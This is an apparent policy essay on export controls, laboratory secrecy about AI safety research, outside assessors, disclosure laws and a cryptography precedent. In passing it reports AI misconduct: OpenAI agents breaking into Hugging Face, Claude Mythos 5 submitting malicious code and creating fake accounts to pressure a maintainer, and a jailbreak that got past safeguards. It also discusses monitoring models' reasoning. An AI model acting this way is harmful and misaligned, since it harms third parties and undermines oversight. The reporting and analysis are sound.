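If the success rate for each step rose to 99 percent, the chance of completing all the steps would rise to about 0.82. Safety researchers also want agents that do each step as asked, so a method that helped an agent exceed 90 percent could be both a safety technique and a controlled export.

The American and Chinese rules treat a researcher's ordinary activities differently:

| Activity | United States | China's draft |
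|---|---|---|
| Posting a new paper | Needs no licence in the ordinary case | Exempt once the work is public; automatic licences cover open-sourcing |
| Releasing model weights to everyone | Outside the controls | Automatic licence if the model is restricted |
| Letting a foreigner use a hosted model | Traditionally no export; the June letter required a licence | Not covered |
| Showing an unpublished method to a foreign colleague at home | A deemed export, though most methods need no licence | Depends on whether technology leaves China |

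China's rules are least clear about the first publication of a restricted method. The draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain, and the ministry's examples of automatic licences include open-sourcing but not a first paper about such a method. The examples are not a complete list, so an official might well approve a paper just as quickly, but an American researcher does not need approval.

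Otherwise, the Chinese draft is rather favourable to cooperation on safety. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the AI controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of losing control. The ministry had consulted major companies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* had earlier reported industry warnings that tight controls would make Chinese AI harder to sell abroad, which may help explain the generous exemptions. China also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making. It can therefore use access to technology to attract partners, though it has not offered safety methods specifically.

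### The American bill to end joint research

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had already proposed banning the joint research that Beijing would license automatically. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model shook confidence in the American lead in AI, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned trade in AI technology and intellectual property with China in both directions, and stopped Americans from doing AI research in China or with the Chinese institutions it covered. Hawley wanted to cut China off from American ingenuity and end what he saw as American subsidies for Chinese innovation.

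Of all these measures, Hawley's bill would have restricted safety researchers the most. It covered AI research in general, so it would have prohibited a professor in California and one at a covered university in Beijing from writing an alignment paper together, just as it would have prohibited two engineers in their position from building a model. Publishing a method openly can take it outside export law, but that would not have helped the professors, because the bill prohibited the collaboration itself.

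The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its failure to pass so far is weak evidence of what legislators think about joint safety research, since most bills never leave committee and this one would also disrupt much ordinary business.

### Rivalry, misuse and politics

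National competition was almost the only reason for Hawley's bill. He described anything that helps Chinese AI as harmful to the United States, and he did not try to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research.

It also explains most of China's list, although the spokesperson emphasised misuse and said the draft is not aimed at any country. The draft also restricts technology for large polysilicon plants, which make material for solar panels and raise no fears of criminal misuse. The rule about the world's ten best models and the ministry's plan to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated also protect a commercial position. A government mainly afraid of misuse would be unlikely to grant an automatic licence for open release, since criminals can download the weights like anyone else. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export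 controls* (2026) cites analysts on preventing an outflow of core technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's rivalry with the US.

荣 names a more specific cause, Manus's attempted sale to Meta. Manus had developed a popular AI agent in China. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The draft's rules on changes of ownership fit this case well. Fear of misuse does explain the items on malicious code and vulnerabilities, the only ones in these accounts that describe an obviously dangerous use.

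The June order is harder to explain by competition. Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, so rivalry was part of the legal argument, but he also shut out the British, who were helping to test the safeguards, and did nothing about the other American models that could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. Fear of misuse fits the timing better, because the order followed a reported jailbreak and Commerce lifted it once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Misuse does not explain why the order divided people by nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The likely reason is that export law, which divides people that way, was the fastest tool available.

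Politics may have contributed. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had called its chief executive a liar. Rasser thinks an objective observer could conclude that personal animosity was a factor, though his proposals do not depend on it. No other department reviewed the decision, which made it easier for animosity to influence it. But the government also asked another developer to limit a release that same month, and it let Anthropic's models back within three weeks, both of which make revenge a less likely motive.

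Officials' motives for keeping the evaluation framework unpublished are the least certain. They could be protecting the tests, denying rivals useful knowledge, or preserving their freedom to decide each case. Whether they publish a list of covered models would help show which, because publishing it would do little harm if they only want to protect the tests. If they still withheld the list, they would probably be preserving their freedom to decide each case. A company that does not know the rules has good reason to keep its next safety method private until an official has seen it.

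## What AI laboratories withhold and why

AI companies were withholding research before any government restricted a model. The best-documented cases come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in most of them the company seems to have been guarding against American competitors, leaks of confidential information or damage to its reputation. China rarely comes up in these cases. A laboratory that hides a method from American competitors would probably hide it even if nobody called safety research a national asset.

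### How to tell the motives apart

A laboratory may withhold work to keep a commercial lead, to keep a dangerous method from criminals, to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, or to stop a foreign country from catching up. Refusing to publish doesn't show which motive applies, since a public paper reaches competitors, criminals, reporters and Chinese laboratories at once. The laboratory's choice of whom to show the unpublished work is better evidence of its motive.

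A company protecting a product keeps a method from all competitors, including American ones, and loses interest in the secret once they have caught up. A company that fears misuse will usually show the work to vetted testers, including foreign ones, and publish after it has fixed the problem. A company avoiding embarrassment releases tests in which its model does well and holds back similar tests in which it does badly. A company acting for national advantage would share the method with American rivals or the Pentagon but not with foreigners, and might divide its own staff by nationality even where export law did not require it.

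None of these signs is conclusive. Someone who favors locking down the laboratories might keep a method from American rivals too, because a spy could steal it from those rivals. Timing can help, since a company that tightens its rules after a competitor's product launch probably has different reasons from one that does so after a White House memorandum. The reason a company gives in public is weak evidence, because citing national security sounds better than admitting a poor test score.

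### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the new rules, certain papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several approvals before releasing anything, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* attributes the embargoes to DeepMind's management and adds that some papers were never released.

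DeepMind's management objected to papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. In some cases it also blocked papers that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, because it did not want to appear "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models in particular. It is unclear how many of the delayed papers dealt with safety, but the ones on vulnerabilities come closest to safety research.

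Commercial advantage explains why DeepMind held back papers about how Gemini works. Reputation is the likelier motive for holding back the unflattering comparisons, which would have taught a competitor very little. Commercial advantage is an even weaker explanation for the vulnerability papers, since publishing them might have hurt a competitor. The reported reason was how publication would look, though fear of misuse could justify a delay while the other company fixed the flaw. Google's own security team, Project Zero, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes, half the length of DeepMind's embargo.

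DeepMind answered that it still shares a lot of research but has to balance this against its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that the policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group, when investors were pressing Google to catch up with OpenAI. American researchers and officials produced most of their documents on interpretability as a national advantage about two years after the merger, so those documents are unlikely to have caused the change.

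Open-weight models follow the best closed ones closely enough that outsiders could find a similar method themselves before a six-month embargo ends. DeepMind has also lost staff, and their knowledge, over its limits on publishing. One scientist told the Financial Times that not being able to publish is a "career killer".

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules would slow research everywhere. She doubted that DeepMind would now release a project as readily as it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. Her company has an interest in free access to other people's research, but so do university safety researchers.

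### The dismissals at OpenAI

For years, OpenAI has had disputes over what its staff may tell outsiders. In April 2024 it fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Two months later one of them, Aschenbrenner, published *Situational Awareness*, which called for stricter secrecy. That August another former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. If he was right, OpenAI was worried about public and political reactions, since lobbyists are poorly placed to judge what would help a foreign laboratory.

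Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had let two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, examine its internal records of the attack. METR is an American nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Korbak was its technical contact. The two groups' report came out in late August and gave the public a much better idea of the attack's scale.

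OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company alleged several violations without describing any, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it did not connect the dismissals to METR. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

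Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They write that Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they write, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over a promise to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written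 reasoning. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that senior colleagues knew about the work. All three deny being the source of a news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, and METR declined to comment. The two accounts may partly describe the same events. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation, so an employee and a manager could sincerely disagree about whether the employee was doing his job or breaking a rule. The letter includes a request that OpenAI explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

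Neither side has suggested that anything reached a foreign government. If Korbak did tell METR too much, he told an American nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in. The case therefore offers little support for the national framing, but it shows how much an outside investigation can depend on a few employees willing to answer questions. Their colleagues may now answer fewer, as the letter predicts, though the people who wrote it had lost their jobs and were hardly neutral.

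### What outside assessors may see and print

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to narrow its work with outside assessors. On September 12, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

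OpenAI gives outside assessors considerable access, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), depending on the task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask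 to speak to others, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are unusually informative about motives for withholding information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects the conclusion. It may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

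Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. Without logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. A company has good legal reasons to stop casual remarks from appearing as established facts, but a rule against reporting unsupported remarks would also suppress some that are true, embarrassing and hard to prove.

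These terms protect trade secrets and the company's reputation, and do not distinguish between assessors by country. Apollo, for example, started in London and will examine unreleased models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. If more interpretability research happens this way, companies could own much of what outsiders learn about their models, even if no government asks for secrecy.

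### What the laboratories still publish

Companies still publish a lot of safety research, including the kind that American campaigners describe as a national advantage. In November 2026 Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, which found that a single neuron in a language model rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. On December 3 its interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. The team said that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic uses on its products, but were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

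A Chinese laboratory can read all of this and learn which approach Anthropic thinks is working and which one has disappointed it, which could save a year of effort. Anthropic published even though Amodei hoped to gain an advantage from interpretability. This is probably the best evidence that the competitiveness framing does not by itself lead a laboratory to secrecy.

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing results too. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute and Anthropic both published reports on the incident in October, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic would have gained little by staying silent once the institute was going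 to publish, so outside testers with a right to publish their findings may do more for openness than a company's goodwill.

OpenAI has published mostly on safeguards and tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and some of the code from the company's tests of whether people can catch misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September with guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before it continues a large training run. In November, after two pauses in training, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI described what this system does without releasing the software, so another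 developer could adopt the 35-second target but would have to build its own system.

The same month, OpenAI released data on how well successive base models predict the company's own code, a release Mowshowitz welcomed. METR calculated from the data that this measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. A company mainly concerned with hiding America's progress from China would not have published those figures.

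Counting published papers cannot show how open the companies are. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). That period ends before the reports about DeepMind and before it became common, in 2025, to frame AI as a national competition. A newer count would still leave out unpublished papers. If a laboratory wrote 20 safety papers one year and published them all, then wrote 40 the next year and published 30, its published output would rise by half while the share it published fell from 100 percent to 75 percent.

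Published tests can also mislead. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that models inside the laboratories often run without the safeguards that the public versions have. He thought the published evaluations might not represent the conditions in which companies actually use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI has said that it intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A safety report on the public version would have told readers little about that risk.

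Chinese laboratories are hard to compare because outsiders know most about the ones that publish. DeepSeek releases its weights, and its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 described the training method and came with a safety assessment. But releasing weights reveals little about what a company knows of its models' dangers, and a laboratory such as Baidu, which keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, may behave differently.

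### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is one of two sets of rules that now push companies towards openness. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those earning over $500 million a year. According to TensorFeed's summary, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say what part outside evaluators played. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about compliance. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

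The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations, safeguards and any outside assessments by the time the model reaches the market. According to The Next Web (2026), the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can check the work.

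Five samples will catch only common faults. If 10 percent of the items in a test are defective, the chance that at least one of them appears among the five is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

If 1 percent are defective, the chance is about 5 percent. Inputs and outputs may also look harmless even when the reasoning between them was not. Inspectors could once read much of that reasoning as text, but Korbak and colleagues warn that models are becoming harder to monitor this way.

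The Californian and European regimes require companies to report on risks, tests and safeguards, but not to publish a method in enough detail for someone else to use it. A company that developed a training method that halved how often its models deceive people would have to describe its risk assessment to Californians and its safeguards to the AI Office, but it could keep the training method and code secret. The European report goes to a regulator, so a university researcher may never see it. These laws help auditors more than other developers, which is roughly what supporters of selective sharing want.

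Internal models get less attention than released ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The company's risk processes cover released models and extend to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, so a developer that wants to hide an unflattering result has to cite one of the four that are.

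### How much the national framing explains

| Withheld item | Stated or reported reason | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind papers on how Gemini works | Strategic and competitive interests | Commercial advantage |
| DeepMind papers in which Gemini compares badly | Reluctance to show weaknesses | Reputation |
| DeepMind papers on other companies' vulnerabilities | Not wanting to appear hostile | Reputation, perhaps some fear of misuse |
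| Evidence behind Apollo's findings at OpenAI | Confidentiality | Commercial advantage, perhaps reputation |
| Employees' remarks that OpenAI has not confirmed | No industry standards yet | Legal and reputational risk |
| Details of a new jailbreak before a fix | Attackers could use it | Fear of misuse |

National advantage is not the most likely motive for withholding any item in the table. The people who complained about DeepMind's rules named OpenAI as the competitor, and OpenAI's conflict with its researchers was about what they told Americans. Anthropic's chief executive has argued more openly than most for beating China, yet the company still publishes the interpretability research that is supposed to help America win.

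Most of the evidence comes from people who left or lost their jobs and who complain about what frustrated them, so it would tend to miss researchers who willingly kept a method from China for patriotic reasons. Companies also seldom need to choose between commercial and national motives, since a method that would help OpenAI would help DeepSeek too. The national framing could be adding to secrecy in cases that commercial interest already explains, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

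On the public record, the national competition framing explains little of the secrecy that companies chose themselves. It has had more effect through governments, as when the Commerce Department cut foreign researchers off from Anthropic's models. It may also give companies a better excuse for withholding information, which can be checked over time against their explanations under SB 53. If a company begins to cite national security for the sort of detail it used to call a trade secret, and still keeps that detail from its American rivals, its motive probably hasn't changed.

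## Whether a state can control research: the record in cryptography

Most of the secrecy at AI companies so far has been the companies' own choice. A government that wanted to keep safety techniques from its rivals would have to silence researchers who would rather publish, and hope that foreigners did not discover the same techniques themselves. The United States tried this from 1977 to 2000 with cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, and began trying it with AI laboratories in 2026.

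Cryptography is the closest precedent because it protects people and also has military uses. A cipher that hides a bank transfer can also hide an order to a submarine. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a better cipher helps with the first job and hinders the second. Officials face much the same problem with an alignment method that would make a rival's AI both less accident-prone and more useful to the rival's army.

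Cryptographic knowledge is also easy to copy. In RSA, a method that still protects much of the internet, the owner of a key picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with another number e. Anyone can then encrypt a message m, written as a number, by computing

c = m^e mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The owner, who knows the primes, can find a number d that reverses this, so that m = c^d mod n. With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, n is 33 and d is 7. The message 4 becomes 64 mod 33, which is 31, and 31^7 mod 33 is 4 again. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33. The method itself fits on a postcard.

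### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

Until the 1970s, nearly all serious American cryptographers worked for the government or for a few companies close to it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, a public-key system, at MIT the following year. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and thousands of readers took up the MIT group's offer to mail its technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

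That July, Joseph Meyer had written to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of the papers and was about to hold a symposium. He warned that publishing cryptographic research, or presenting it where foreigners could hear it, might break the arms export regulations, which treated encryption equipment and technical data about it as munitions. Meyer worked for the NSA but wrote as a private member of the institute, and a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

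The universities took the letter seriously for a few months. MIT held back the reports while its lawyers studied the regulations, then mailed them at the end of the year. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman in court but were less sure about his students, so at the symposium in October Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood next to him. The letter delayed the MIT reports but kept nothing secret. In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that using the regulations to stop cryptographers from publishing would violate the First Amendment, though the government did not publicise this advice at the time.

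The NSA had more legal power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says disclosure would harm national security. Anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. In April 1978 the office sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor whose group had built a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both kept the technical details to themselves but complained to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested on his behalf. The government withdrew Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's that October.

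The orders were legally sound but politically damaging. They also covered only inventions that someone tried to patent, so they could not stop a professor from publishing a cipher without seeking a patent.

### Admiral Inman and voluntary review

The NSA had almost never explained itself in public before its new director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, gave an interview to *Science* in 1978. In January 1979 he told a military electronics association why he wanted limits on publication. He argued that foreign governments that read American papers might adopt better ciphers, which would deprive the United States of intelligence, and that papers on codebreaking might expose weaknesses in the ciphers the US government used. Inman thought that existing laws dealt badly with both risks and that Congress might have to pass a new one.

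Researchers answered that American businesses needed good ciphers too. The researchers also could not judge Inman's claims, because the evidence was secret. AI researchers may likewise be unable to judge officials' reasons for withholding a safety technique, since officials can rarely say in public what a rival's army would do with it.

Inman got a compromise instead of the law he wanted. The American Council on Education, a university association, brought together a study group of academics and the NSA's top lawyer, and in February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review before publication. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA, which would quickly say whether it wanted anything changed, delayed or left out, and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. If the author disagreed, a committee of five could review the paper and give advice, but the author could still publish regardless.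 The NSA's director would appoint two of the committee's members and the president's science adviser the other three.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought researchers should not accept even voluntary restraint. Some cryptographers submitted their papers for review and others ignored the system. The NSA objected to few of the papers it saw. Meanwhile the field was growing quickly. Cryptographers held the first annual CRYPTO conference in Santa Barbara six months after the group's report, and a European series began the next year. American authors could ignore the review, and it had no influence over authors in Israel, Belgium or Japan. In 1985 the Reagan administration's directive on fundamental research made classification the main means of controlling federally funded science.

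The arrangement probably did more to calm the dispute than to keep anything secret. Its best feature was that the NSA had to make a specific request about a specific paper. An AI laboratory could adopt the same rule, although a company that needs the government's approval for its next model might not feel free to ignore a request.

### PGP, Bernstein and the end of the controls

By the 1990s the argument had moved from papers to software. Officials no longer tried very hard to stop researchers from describing strong ciphers, but companies still needed a licence to export programs that used them. The State Department usually gave mass-market software quick approval only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values as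 a 40-bit key.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email, and gave it to friends to distribute. One of them posted it on American computer networks, and copies reached other countries almost immediately. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the second version, which came out in 1992 with a cipher designed in Switzerland. The export rules thus helped move some of the development overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Officials did not restrict the export of books, so anyone abroad could scan the code.

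As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned an unrestricted hash function into a restricted cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government was requiring permission in advance, which the First Amendment almost never allows. A district judge agreed, as did two of three appeals judges in May 1999. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before they could decide. A court dismissed the rest of the suit in 2003. The case therefore did not settle whether the government may restrict source code, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects it.

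The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys, a condition that Commerce dropped two years later. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, and anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government.

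The controls had failed to keep foreigners from getting strong ciphers. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. But large American companies had complied with the controls for years, so many people abroad used weak encryption although strong ciphers were available. The NSA could not stop foreigners from learning how to build strong ciphers, but it could delay their use through these companies, and that delay may have been valuable to an agency that reads foreign messages.

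### Secrets that lasted

Everything in these disputes was either already public or had an author who wanted to publish it. Governments and companies had more success controlling research that outsiders didn't know about.

In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard found a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher, which gradually reveals the key. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and, after talking to the NSA, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the method independently and published it in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that disclosure would have weakened the "competitive advantage the United States enjoyed" in cryptography. This is an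 early example of officials and a company withholding knowledge that helps protect ciphers in order to preserve a national advantage, the same reason people now give for guarding AI research.

The British codebreaking agency GCHQ kept a secret even longer but gained less from it. Three of its mathematicians worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, including a version of RSA in 1973. Researchers in the United States reinvented RSA about four years later, but GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until 1997.

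Leaks ended two other corporate secrets sooner:

- The company RSA Data Security sold software containing its RC4 cipher from 1987 without publishing the design. In 1994 someone posted it anonymously online.
- In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman, wrote a paper on fast ciphers at Xerox. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

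These examples probably understate how long secrets can last, since the list cannot include any that are still secret. They do suggest that a secret lasts a long time only when few people know it, most of them have little reason to leave or talk, and hardly anyone else is looking for it, as was true of the attack IBM kept secret.

### The pause of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told American officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In October OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which alarmed several leading outside cryptographers, according to The Information's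 *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

All three companies then paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had stopped by October, and Google stopped in November. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff not to use the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography (The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*). The reported fear was that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", a phrase repeated in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. VandeHei was less sure that every laboratory had complied.

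The public heard about the weaknesses on December 2, when the NSA urged organisations that run national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

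The NSA has since shown the companies a draft of stricter rules. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look for itself at any significant finding, and limits on how commercial users can use AI models to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

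On December 8 the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping the companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

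The pause may have affected AI safety research directly. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models to learn what they can do before release. Such tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, and if the pause covers them as well as deliberate attempts to break ciphers, the companies will know less about their next models. Neither the companies nor the NSA has said whether it covers them.

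Anthropic handled another cryptographic discovery differently that autumn. Its AI had found a new quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. The company showed the work privately to several cryptographers and published it on November 30. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a review group of respected cryptographers found that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice. Publication was easy because the attack was impractical, but the cryptographers made that judgement without security clearances, and everyone else could check it once the work was published.

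### Whether the pause can work

The main argument for secrecy is that replacing a cipher takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to new ciphers in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will be slower. If someone published a practical attack before then, criminals could use it against anyone still using the old cipher. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) opposes the proposed rules but notes another of the NSA's concerns, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material. They can read the stored messages once a method becomes available, even if the senders have since changed ciphers.

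Officials also fear that China will steal the work, which VandeHei reports as one reason for the pause. That fear explains why they would want the research stopped and not just kept secret, since a spy cannot steal a method that nobody has developed. Speaking about codebreaking, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Campaigners for interpretability funding used nearly the same words.

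OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports government control of codebreaking research. He called it a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. His argument is about who should decide, and it could be correct even if the research does not stay secret.

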